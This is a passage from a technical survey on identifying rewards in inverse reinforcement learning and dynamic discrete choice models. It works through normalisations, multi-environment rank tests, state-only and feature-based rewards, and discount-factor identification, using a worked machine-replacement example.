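One defence of the practice is that the choice of normalisation does not matter for policies that add a known amount to a reward, as the subsidy of 0.9 and many other policies do. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki proved this for market entry and exit. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that Norets and Tang (2014) extended the result to policies that multiply every reward by the same number and, like Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, found that forecasts for changed transition probabilities are generally not identified.

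Potential shaping explains the pattern. Two rewards that fit the old data differ only by shaping, and they give the same forecast if that difference still counts as shaping in the new environment with the new discount factor. Adding the same known amounts to both rewards doesn't change the difference between them. For example, if the firm pays the operator a premium of 1 for replacing a worn machine, both columns of the machine's table predict that the operator will keep 84 per cent of new machines and 30 per cent of worn ones.

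Removing an action is also safe, provided that the states and the effects of the remaining actions stay the same. Changing one action's reward by a percentage usually isn't safe. For example, if the reward of replacing is assumed to be zero, a 10 per cent rise in replacement costs changes nothing. If the cost of replacing an engine rises by a percentage, for instance because mechanics' wages go up, Rust's forecast of how replacements respond relies on his assumptions that replacing an engine costs the same at any mileage and that running a new one costs nothing.

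Kalouptsidi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test that requires only the transition probabilities. Define

A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

This matrix gives the change in the rewards of action a when the observer changes the assumed rewards of J. For the machine, with replacing as the reference action, its second row is (0.9, 0.1): raising the assumed r(N,replace) by 1 raises the inferred r(W,keep) by 0.9, and raising r(W,replace) by 1 raises it by 0.1. Now let a policy multiply the list of rewards r_a by a matrix H_a and add any known amounts, and write Ã_a for the same matrix computed with the new transitions and discount factor. Every normalisation yields the same predicted behaviour exactly when, for each action a,

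H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J

If only the environment or the discount factor changes, the condition becomes A_a = Ã_a. For the short-sighted operator, Ã_a is the identity matrix, so the condition would hold only if keeping and replacing led to the same next states. If the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, the only changes of this form guaranteed to satisfy the condition for any transitions are adding known amounts to the rewards, multiplying all rewards by the same number, and shifting every reward by the same amount.

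When rewards change, the agent's gain in value is harder to predict than its behaviour. If every reward is doubled, the predicted behaviour is the same under every normalisation, but the predicted gain depends on the level of the rewards and so on the normalisation. If known amounts are added to the rewards instead, both the behaviour and the gain are identified.

### The log of the policy as a stand-in reward

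Some questions can be answered without a normalisation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses log π(a|s), the log of the observed policy, as if it were the reward. With λ = 1, this is the member of the family with v = 0 in every state. For the machine, it is the candidate with D = 0, where the future plays no part in the operator's choices.

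log π may be a poor description of what the agent wants. But van der Laan and colleagues prove that replacing the true reward with log π lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of the true V over the starting states. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore identified, just as the machine's candidates with D = 0 and D = 2 gave the same difference between two maintenance plans.

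The result also covers an agent that re-optimises after losing some of its options, or that starts to choose more or less noisily. The observer can predict the agent's new policy and how much value it gains or loses relative to the old one. These predictions require the original transition probabilities and discount factor. An observer who used log π to forecast the short-sighted operator would predict no change in behaviour, which differs from both the 64 and 18 per cent answers.

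Since log π and the transition probabilities are observable, estimating these quantities is an ordinary statistical problem. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate the policy and the transitions with flexible machine learning methods, insert them into the formula for the quantity of interest, and add a correction that removes the leading error. The resulting confidence intervals are valid if the first estimates are accurate enough. The intervals measure only sampling error, so if the quantity depends on a normalisation, a narrow interval is not evidence that the normalisation is right.

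They generalise the reference action to a reference policy for observers who need the reward itself, and fix the average reward under that policy in each state. Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual normalisation. Giving all actions equal weight and setting the average to zero is also an assumption, though it looks more even-handed. For the machine, it implies that D = 0.26 and that the short-sighted operator would keep 46 per cent of worn machines. The observer can instead estimate the average in each state from a second data set, if it records the rewards that people actually received when their actions followed the reference policy.

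## Comparing behaviour across environments and discount factors

Instead of fixing the missing number for each state by normalisation, an observer can infer it from a second set of choices, provided that both sets reflect the same reward and the future affects them differently. Suppose the machine's operator has a colleague at another firm who runs the same make of machine for the same reward, but with a discount factor of 0.5, which the observer knows. The colleague gives present reward the same weight as the operator does, but gives future value less. The observer can therefore compare their records to infer how much of the operator's behaviour is due to future value.

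### Two policies and one reward

Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Mark everything that belongs to the second agent with a tilde. Their formula for the reward, λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) | s,a ], holds for each agent with that agent's own policy, value function, discount factor and transitions. Both expressions describe the same reward, so they must be equal, which gives

λ log( π(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ) = γ · E[ v(s′) | s,a ] − γ̃ · Ẽ[ ṽ(s′) | s,a ] − v(s) + ṽ(s)

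(The printed version has v in the second expectation, but it should be the second agent's ṽ.) The observer knows the left-hand side, and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown values, so n states and k actions give n × k linear equations in 2n unknowns.

If two pairs of value functions both solve the equations, their differences w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ · E[ w(s′) | s,a ] = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Ẽ[ w̃(s′) | s,a ]

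for every state and action. In other words, some change to the reward counts as potential shaping for both agents at once. Constant functions always satisfy this equation, because adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour. Cao and colleagues call a pair of decision problems value-distinguishing if the equation forces at least one of w and w̃ to be constant. Their second theorem states that for such a pair, either no reward fits both agents or exactly one does, up to an added constant.

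The machine passes this test for any two different discount factors. Let d = w(N) − w(W), and define d̃ similarly. Replacing leads to a new machine from either state, so the equations for replacing in N and in W have the same future terms. Subtracting the second from the first gives d = d̃. Subtracting the equation for replacing in W from the one for keeping in W gives γd = γ̃d̃. Hence (γ − γ̃)d = 0, and since the discount factors differ, d is zero and w is constant.

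The same two comparisons recover the reward. Suppose the colleague keeps 85.9 per cent of new machines and 60.6 per cent of worn ones. Then

D − D̃ = log(0.141/0.394) − log(0.2/0.6) = 0.07

0.9D − 0.5D̃ = log(0.606/0.394) − log(0.4/0.6) = 0.84

and the solution is D = 2.0. Running a worn machine for another period therefore has a higher immediate reward than replacing it, which the operator's own records could never have shown.

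### Which pairs are informative

With the same discount factor, the machine passes the test when paired with any other set of transition probabilities, including those of the cheaper make that wears out with probability 0.8. A pair can fail only if both the transitions and the discount factor change. This happens, for example, if the second operator is more patient, with γ̃ = 0.96, and one in 16 of the machines that would have been new next period is worn instead. The chance of a new machine after any action is then 15/16 of what it was, and 0.96 × 15/16 = 0.9, the first operator's discount factor. In a problem with two states, the future affects a choice only through the discounted chance of reaching the better state. The two operators therefore behave identically whatever the reward, and the second record gives no further information about it.

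Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can check directly. For each agent i, stack the matrices I − γᵢPₐ for all actions into one tall matrix Mᵢ. Observing two agents identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when

rank [ M₁ M₂ ] = 2n − 1

The required rank is one less than the number of columns because a constant added to the reward cannot be identified from any behaviour. For three agents, the matrix has the rows [ M₁ M₂ 0 ] and [ M₁ 0 M₃ ], and its rank must be 3n − 1. If two agents differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to stacking the differences between the actions' transition matrices and checking that the result has rank n − 1. For the machine, these differences are (−0.5, 0.5) in state N and (−1, 1) in state W, which together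 have rank 1, as required.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. They also tested a 100-cell grid in which moves did not go as intended with probability 0.2 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This pair also met the rank condition, and the method recovered the true reward up to a constant. The randomly generated environments are a favourable case, however, because every action in them affects the chance of reaching every state.

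### Variables the agent cannot influence

Real problems often include variables that no action affects, such as the weather or the state of the economy. Rolland and colleagues prove that if such a variable's next value depends only on its current value, the reward is unidentifiable, no matter how many agents the observer watches or how differently the variable behaves in their environments.

Suppose the machine's factory has busy and quiet seasons that the operator can't influence, and we add any function g of the season to the reward of every action. The operator collects the same expected total of g whatever they do, so their behaviour stays the same. This holds for every discount factor and every pattern of seasons, so observing more factories doesn't help identify g. We may learn from the records that replacing a machine costs more in the busy season, but not how much better the busy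 season is overall. This doesn't affect forecasts of the operator's behaviour as long as they still can't influence the seasons.

In practice, the ambiguity can be much greater than this. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of corporate investment, in which a firm chooses its capital stock while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so the rank should be 799. For two environments that differed only in the size of the productivity shocks, the rank was only 552. The function of productivity alone accounts for 19 of the 247 missing dimensions. The others remain because changing the size of the shocks does little to separate present from future rewards.

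### Do the agents share one reward?

The method relies on the assumption that both agents have the same reward. The data can contradict this assumption, because there are usually more equations than the values can satisfy. If the pair passes the rank test, n × k − (2n − 1) restrictions are left over. That makes 55 for the random environments above, but only one for the machine:

change in log odds of keeping in N = ½ · change in log odds of keeping in W

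The log odds of keeping a machine, log(π(keep)/π(replace)), are higher for the colleague than for the operator by 0.42 for new machines (state N) and 0.84 for worn ones (state W), so a shared reward could explain both records. If the colleague had kept 80 per cent of new machines and 61 per cent of worn ones, no shared reward could have explained both.

Passing is weak evidence, though, because the restriction would detect a colleague who paid more for every replacement but miss one who received a bonus of 1 in every period that started with a new machine. The bonus is the same for both actions, so it cancels from the comparison of keeping with replacing. It still raises the value of having a new machine, and the observer would attribute the resulting change in behaviour to the colleague's discount factor. The estimate of D would be 0.75 instead of 2, and the estimated advantage of keeping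 a worn machine would fall from 1.39 to 0.27.

Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent whose environment changes over time, which makes a shared reward more plausible. But an agent who foresees the change will plan for it, so the observer must also assume that the agent treats each environment as permanent.

### When the observer designs the environments

Amin and Singh study an observer who can choose the environments and an agent who never makes mistakes. Each of the agent's choices gives only an inequality between rewards, so two environments are rarely enough. They show that, when rewards depend only on the state, a well-designed sequence of environments can tighten these inequalities enough to determine the rewards' numerical values.

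The observer first looks for the best state. Each experiment groups the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice reveals which of the two has the higher reward, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The observer can find the worst state in the same way. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best one with probability 1 − α. The observer raises α in the next experiment if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. The α at which the agent becomes indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

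This search can run on all states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough to determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. They prove that picking the most informative environment at each step needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They also simulated an agent in mazes of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The observer could only move the walls. When the observer used a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings left an error of over 5 in some cell's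 reward.

### Pairs that barely pass

A pair can pass the rank test and still be useless in practice. For the operator and a colleague with discount factor γ̃, the equations combine to

(0.9 − γ̃) · D = [ change in log odds of keeping in W ] − γ̃ · (D − D̃)

where the observer gets D − D̃ from the replacement frequencies, as before. Any error on the right-hand side is divided by 0.9 − γ̃. A colleague with a discount factor of 0.89 would keep 80.2 per cent of new machines and 40.5 per cent of worn ones, which is almost what the operator does, and the observer would have to find D from these tiny differences.

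The machine has four rewards, and each record narrows them down to a plane in four-dimensional space. Both planes contain the direction in which all four rewards change by the same amount. If they share no other direction, they meet in a line, and the reward is identified up to a constant. But if the planes are nearly parallel, a small error in either moves that line a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the second principal angle, which for the machine is the angle between the planes, setting aside the shared direction. The table shows this angle for three possible colleagues, along with the standard error of D when the observer has 1,000 periods of records from each person and the true D is 2.

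| How the colleague differs from the operator | Angle | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 18° | 0.3 |
| Cheaper make of machine, which wears out with probability 0.8 | 8° | 0.7 |
| Discount factor of 0.89 | 0.4° | 13 |

All three pairs pass the rank test, but the third would need about 1,800 times as much data as the first to reach the same precision.

Errors in the estimated transitions cause further trouble, because they can make a failing pair appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix [ M₁ M₂ ] must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. (A singular value near zero means that some change in the values hardly affects the equations.)

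Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which ignoring this problem leads to the reverse of the true reward. An agent gets a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Its actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. The agent therefore acts nearly at random in both, and the reversed reward fits its behaviour almost perfectly. The two environments still pass the rank test as long as actions in the second have any effect. In a third environment, where actions matter, a program trained on the reversed reward would head for the state with no true reward.

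They also prove a bound for two observed agents. If both agents' behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss from using that reward in any environment with the same discount factor is at most

ε̂ / ( C · sin²(θ/2) )

where θ is the second principal angle and C depends on the decision problem. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. The bound is useful mainly for comparing pairs of environments, because C can be extremely small. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than λ, one factor in their formula for 1/C is already about 500 million.

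### Rewards that transfer without being fully identified

Finding a good policy for one new environment may not require knowing the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed agents gives the optimal policy in a new environment exactly when observing another agent there would not narrow the reward down further. The remaining ambiguity is then potential shaping in the new environment too. Their investment model meets this condition. Its two environments leave 247 dimensions undetermined, but the inferred reward correctly predicts the firm's behaviour in a third, where the shocks are at least 15 times as large. They found the same in a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The agent cannot control the wind, so the reward is never identified, but observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern.

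Transfer can also work in one direction only. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

With only one observed environment, exact transfer to all nearby environments is impossible unless the observer restricts the form of the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that approximate transfer is still possible if the new environment is similar enough to the observed one, as measured by the largest principal angle between them. An observer who can choose which environments to observe should therefore pick ones that differ from each other, with at least one close to the environment where the reward will be used.

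*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of environments for agents that follow the soft choice rule. Its method estimates how much each available environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstration from the most informative one. The paper proves that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations from those environments cannot reduce it.

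In a test with 100 random mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The agent wandered at random there, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding. The proof covers a version that first cycles through all the environments for a while, but the version that skipped this step did better in the mazes.

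Villin and colleagues also measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments. The loss was 0.13 when the method chose the environments from the start and 0.20 when it cycled through them. When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, inferring a reward gave a loss of 0.24, while copying the agent's behaviour gave 0.20. In a new environment, a poorly identified reward can therefore do worse than imitation.

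If the new environment's transitions also have to be estimated, they introduce further errors. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can help to take the new environment into account while learning the reward from the old one. However, the method starts from a normalisation, so a wrong normalisation would carry over into the new policy.

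## Restricting the form of the reward

An observer with records of only one agent can still narrow down the possible rewards by restricting what the reward may depend on. Any two rewards that fit the same behaviour differ by potential shaping, h(s) − γ · E[ h(s′) | s,a ]. If the observer assumes that the reward does not depend on the action, then the difference between any two candidates does not depend on it either. The assumption therefore identifies the reward up to a constant if constants are the only shaping terms that do not depend on the action. The same reasoning applies to rewards built from a few known features and to rewards that leave out a particular variable.

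### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed the algorithm in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn rewards that stay valid when the environment changes. They proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward can produce the right behaviour in every environment only if it too depends only on the state. In their example, an agent in state S moves to A or B and then returns to S. It earns 1 for each visit to A and loses 1 for each visit to B. A reward of 1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B fits the same behaviour. If the two actions swap their effects, an agent with this second reward goes to B every time.

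A state-only reward puts a tight limit on behaviour. All actions in a state have the same reward, so the agent can prefer one to another only because of where they lead. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the observed policy exactly when some function v satisfies

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ · ( E[ v(s′) | s,a ] − E[ v(s′) | s,b ] )

for every state s and action a, where b is any fixed comparison action. With n states and k actions, this gives n × (k − 1) equations for n unknown values, and adding a constant to v changes nothing. At least one equation is therefore left over, and most policies violate it.

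No reward that depends only on the next state can explain the machine operator's choices. The equation requires D, the value of having a new machine rather than a worn one, to be −3.08 in state N and 0.45 in state W. Replacing makes a new machine more likely from either state, so an operator who cared only about which machine comes next would favour replacing in both states or keeping in both. If such an operator kept 40 per cent of worn machines, they would have to keep 45 per cent of new ones, but the actual operator keeps 80 per cent.

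So the assumption can be tested, unlike fixing the reward of one action, which fits any records. When the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing v by least squares, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. For the machine, this gives D = −0.26. The reward for keeping a new machine is then still 1.27 higher than for replacing it, and the operator supposedly values a worn machine above a new one. The model therefore still needs a replacement cost, even with v chosen by least squares.

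If the equations have a solution, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls this a completeness condition on the transitions. The observer can check it with the rank test that Rolland and colleagues apply to differences between actions when two agents differ only in their discount factors. The machine passes this test, so if the operator had kept 45 per cent of new machines, the observer could have concluded that a new machine earns 0.36 more per period than a worn one.

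### Linked states

Fu and colleagues give a condition that an observer can check by looking at which states lead to which. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, which may be one of the two. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked to each other.

Suppose that transitions are deterministic. For a state-only reward to remain state-only after shaping, h must have the same value at all the states the agent could move to next from any given state. Linked states must therefore have the same value of h, and if all states are linked, h is constant.

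*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives two environments that are not decomposable. One has two states, and the agent can only alternate between them. The other is a grid coloured like a chessboard, where each move leads to a cell of the other colour, so black cells are linked only to black cells and white cells only to white ones. Cao and colleagues' argument shows the ambiguity that remains on the grid. If c is added to the reward of every white cell and c/γ is subtracted from the reward of every black one, the two changes cancel over each pair of steps that starts on white, whichever route the agent takes. Letting the agent stay where it is solves the problem, because each cell is then linked to its neighbours. The *Primer* leaves open whether standard benchmarks such as Atari games are decomposable.

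When transitions are random, decomposability is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose that in every state the agent can either move to B for certain or take an even gamble between A and C. All three states are linked, but adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 1 in C leaves the value of the gamble unchanged, so the agent behaves the same. Cao and colleagues give a simpler example, an environment with only one action, where chance can link all the states but the agent never makes a choice.

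They show that decomposability is necessary and sufficient if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The reward can be identified without meeting this condition. Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in random environments with 16 states and four actions, because choices in different states provide different comparisons.

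*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that reward recovery can fail even when decomposability holds. It proposes requiring instead that P − I have rank n − 1, where P is the transition matrix. But the two-state cycle meets this requirement, and the behavior of an agent that can only alternate between two states reveals nothing about its reward, so the rank test on differences between actions is safer.

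### Rewards built from known features

Ng and Russell already wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known functions of the state. These functions, called features, can also depend on the action. The unknowns are then the d weights θ and the n values v, and Cao and colleagues' formula for the family of rewards becomes a set of linear equations, one for each state and action:

θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a) − v(s) + γ · E[ v(s′) | s,a ] = λ log π(a|s)

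If these equations have a solution, the weights are identified exactly when no weighted sum of the features, with weights that are not all zero, is a potential shaping term. A constant feature always violates this condition, so the observer has to leave it out. In matrix form, the feature columns placed beside the stacked matrices I − γP_a must have rank d + n.

The condition can fail for a single feature, however many states there are. Suppose one feature of a driver's reward is progress towards the destination, measured as the current distance to go minus the discounted distance to go after the next step. This is potential shaping with h equal to the distance, so the feature's weight does not affect the driver's choices. If progress is measured without discounting and γ is close to 1, the weight is identified but very hard to estimate.

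Features can pass the rank test and still be wrong. In the machine example, two natural features are a running cost for worn machines and a replacement cost. The observer has to decide whether the running cost applies in the period when the operator replaces a worn machine. It does if the old machine works until the end of the period, but not if the new one takes over at once.

| | New machine takes over at once | Old machine works until the end of the period |
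|---|---|---|
| Running cost of a worn machine | 1.30 | 2.88 |
| Replacement cost | 1.88 | 3.18 |
| D | 1.10 | 3.98 |
| Share of new and worn machines that a short-sighted operator keeps | 87% and 64% | 96% and 96% |

Both versions pass the rank test and reproduce the records exactly. The machine example has as many unknowns as equations, so no equation is left over to test either version. With more states and the same two features, the observer could compare how well the two versions fit.

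### Excluded variables

An excluded variable affects future states but not the current reward. One example is a patient's total drug costs for the year under an insurance plan for older Americans. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) describes a study of such a plan by Finkelstein and colleagues (2015). Patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full price up to $5,726. Below the $2,510 threshold, a prescription costs the patient the same whether the total is $1,000 or $2,400. Patients who ignore the future would therefore buy equally often at both totals, while those who look ahead would cut back as they approach the threshold.

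The machine can have an excluded variable too. Suppose that the operator occasionally learns, before choosing, that the next job is a hard one, which wears out a new machine with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The job does not change the current reward of keeping or replacing, and hard jobs are rare enough to leave the values of new and worn machines as they were. The log odds of keeping a new machine then change by

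−γ · (0.8 − 0.5) · D

If the operator keeps 74.8 per cent of new machines before hard jobs and 80 per cent otherwise, the change is −0.297. With γ = 0.9, D must be 1.10. The observer has recovered the reward up to a constant without fixing the reward of any action. The hard jobs are in effect a second environment within the same record. Because the operator already plans for them, the observer need not assume that the operator treats each environment as permanent.

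In general, an excluded variable identifies the reward for a known γ if every shaping other than a constant would make the reward depend on that variable. This condition fails if the variable changes the future equally for all actions. The problem arises in a study of margarine purchases in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020). The study assumes that the price of a rival brand does not affect what a household gets from buying its chosen brand today, but helps predict future prices. Each household is loyal to the brand it bought last, and its loyalty stays the same whether it buys that brand again or buys no margarine. Rival prices then affect the future equally after both choices, so the household's response to them does not show how it values the future.

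### When the discount factor is unknown

So far the observer has known γ. Magnac and Thesmar showed that the data cannot determine γ without further restrictions. Fixing the reward of one action does not help. If replacing has zero reward, D is 1.10 whatever γ is, and the reward for keeping a worn machine is −0.405 + 1.10γ. An observer who believes γ is below 0.37 would conclude that keeping a worn machine gives a lower immediate reward than replacing it, and one who believes γ is higher would conclude the opposite. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers usually just pick a plausible value, such as 0.95.

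An observer can infer only the product γD, which is 0.989, from the hard jobs. If the observer also knows γ, they can compute D. If they instead know that replacing has the same reward in both states, it follows that D is 1.10 and γ is 0.9.

Abbring and Daljord generalise this calculation. Let J be a reference action with zero reward, and suppose that action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. With λ = 1, subtracting the log odds of a against J in s₂ from those in s₁ gives

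log( π(a|s₁) / π(J|s₁) ) − log( π(a|s₂) / π(J|s₂) ) = γ · Δ · (I − γP_J)⁻¹ψ_J

Here Δ = [ p_a(s₁) − p_J(s₁) ] − [ p_a(s₂) − p_J(s₂) ], where p_a(s) is the list of transition probabilities after action a in state s. Δ measures how the effect of choosing a rather than J on the next state differs between s₁ and s₂. The last factor is the value function computed from choice frequencies, as in the earlier formula for normalised rewards. The only unknown in the equation is γ.

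If J resets the state, as replacing the machine does, the right-hand side is proportional to γ and there is at most one solution. Otherwise γ also affects the value function, and the right-hand side can rise and then fall as γ increases. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit, because the agent may care little about large differences in future value or a lot about small ones. If the agent in this example took action *a* in the second state 48 per cent of the time instead of 49, no discount factor would fit, because the observed response would be larger than any γ could produce.

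When no solution exists, at least one assumption is wrong. Suppose an observer assumes that each action, keeping or replacing the machine, has the same reward in both states. Under this assumption, the log odds of keeping would differ by 0.55γ between N and W. They actually differ by 1.79, so γ would have to be 3.26, but a discount factor can't exceed 1.

A false assumption can also go unnoticed. Suppose a dealer pays 0.1 more for a new machine than for a worn one, and the observer ignores this. From the operator's response to hard jobs, the observer would then infer γ = 0.98 instead of 0.9, which is still plausible. If the dealer paid 1 more, the estimate would be 1.72, and the observer would know that something was wrong because a discount factor can't exceed 1.

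Several exclusion restrictions together can leave only one possible discount factor. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But when they added errors too small to change the choice probabilities at two decimal places, no discount factor satisfied both restrictions. Discount factors from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91 then fitted about equally well. In such cases, Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting all plausible discount factors and computing the rewards and forecasts for each.

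### Present bias and other forms of discounting

With a single discount factor, the agent's weights fall by the same proportion every period, but people often behave differently. Many prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. A common model of this present bias gives later periods weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where β is below 1. Delaying a reward from the current period to the next multiplies its weight by βδ, while each further period of delay multiplies it only by δ.

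Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, in a 2020 manuscript made public in 2025, extend the excluded-variable method to people who are present-biased and foresee that they will remain so. The method then needs at least two exclusion restrictions, because both β and δ are unknown. If the two resulting equations have no common factor, at most n² pairs of β and δ satisfy them in an infinite-horizon problem with n states. The same approach shows that with ordinary discounting, a single informative restriction leaves at most n possible discount factors.

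In practice, β and δ are hard to tell apart. Choices in the second-to-last period depend only on the product βδ, so the observer needs at least three periods of data. Even then, β and δ enter most terms of the equations together. In 100 simulations of a million people choosing over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, Abbring and colleagues found that the estimates of βδ stayed close to 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ varied widely. They suggest looking instead for people who pay to restrict their own future choices, which is more direct evidence that someone expects to be tempted.

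Knowing how someone discounts does not remove the ambiguity in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents with any known discount function, including hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + kt). Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. The reward is −1 for joining, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefits in the period after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

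The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive one joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. The observer has to know the person's type, because each type leads to different candidate rewards.

Skalse and Abate study naive and sophisticated agents whose choices are noisy in the same way as under the soft choice rule. They prove that if every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, the policy determines the reward up to one free number per state, as it does with ordinary discounting. The remaining ambiguity is a modified form of potential shaping. It has no simple formula, so the observer has to compute it backwards from the end of the episode.

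This matters for helping the gym member follow a consistent plan, which requires predicting what the same reward would imply under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that in any such environment where actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-final state, for every reward, another reward produces the same observed behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only possible exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next period (0.5 for the gym member), and even then the problem remains in some environments.

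## Finite horizons with a known terminal reward

So far, the operator's problem has had no final period. Suppose now that the firm will close on a known date and that the operator will then get nothing for the machine, whether it is new or worn. At the last decision, the operator therefore compares only immediate rewards. At the decision before that, the operator also considers the reward in the final period. If the reward function is the same in every period, any change in behaviour as the closing date approaches must come from having fewer periods left, so the observer can use that change to measure how much the operator values future rewards.

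The table shows the shares of new and worn machines that the operator keeps under the two earlier normalised rewards, one where replacing has zero reward and one where keeping does.

| Decisions left, including this one | Replace set to zero | Keep set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| No closing date | 80.0% and 40.0% | 80.0% and 40.0% |
| 3 | 80.0% and 40.0% | 80.0% and 40.0% |
| 2 | 80.7% and 42.2% | 80.8% and 42.4% |
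| 1 | 86.8% and 64.2% | 69.4% and 17.7% |

The two rewards still lead to almost the same behaviour two decisions before the end, but they are easy to tell apart at the last decision. Records that stopped a little earlier would therefore be nearly useless for distinguishing them.

### Deterministic environments

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that follow the soft choice rule up to a deadline, with the same reward function in every period and no reward afterwards. Its main results are for deterministic environments, where each action in a state always leads to the same next state.

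In such an environment the agent chooses its whole path. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(total reward), so the observer can calculate the difference between two paths' total rewards by taking the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Kim and colleagues call this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that the observer can also work out the reward of each action in each state, up to a constant.

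Getting from totals to single rewards is a matter of solving linear equations, and it works only if the paths differ enough in what they contain. An example from Cao and colleagues has three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, B leads back to A, and C leads to B. With five decisions and no discounting, three of the possible paths visit the states this often:

| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
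|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No row is a combination of the other two, so adding reward to any one state would favour some paths over others and change the agent's choices.

If C leads back to A instead of to B, every path of five decisions that starts in A visits A three times and the other states a total of two times. Raising the reward in A by 1 and lowering it in B and C by 1 then adds the same amount to every path's total reward, so the agent behaves as before. A later deadline doesn't change this, because the agent is in A at every other decision whatever it does. The observer can still compare the rewards in B and C, but can't compare either with the reward in A.

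The two versions differ in the lengths of their loops. In the original, the agent can return to A in two steps or three, and by combining these loops it can make a round trip of any length from two steps up. In the altered version, every loop has an even length. Kim and colleagues consider deterministic environments where the agent can get from every state and action to every other. They prove that the reward in such an environment is strongly identifiable for all sufficiently late deadlines if and only if the loop lengths have no common divisor greater than one. If the agent can reach every state and action in exactly T₀ steps from some starting point, then 2T₀ + 1 decisions are enough.

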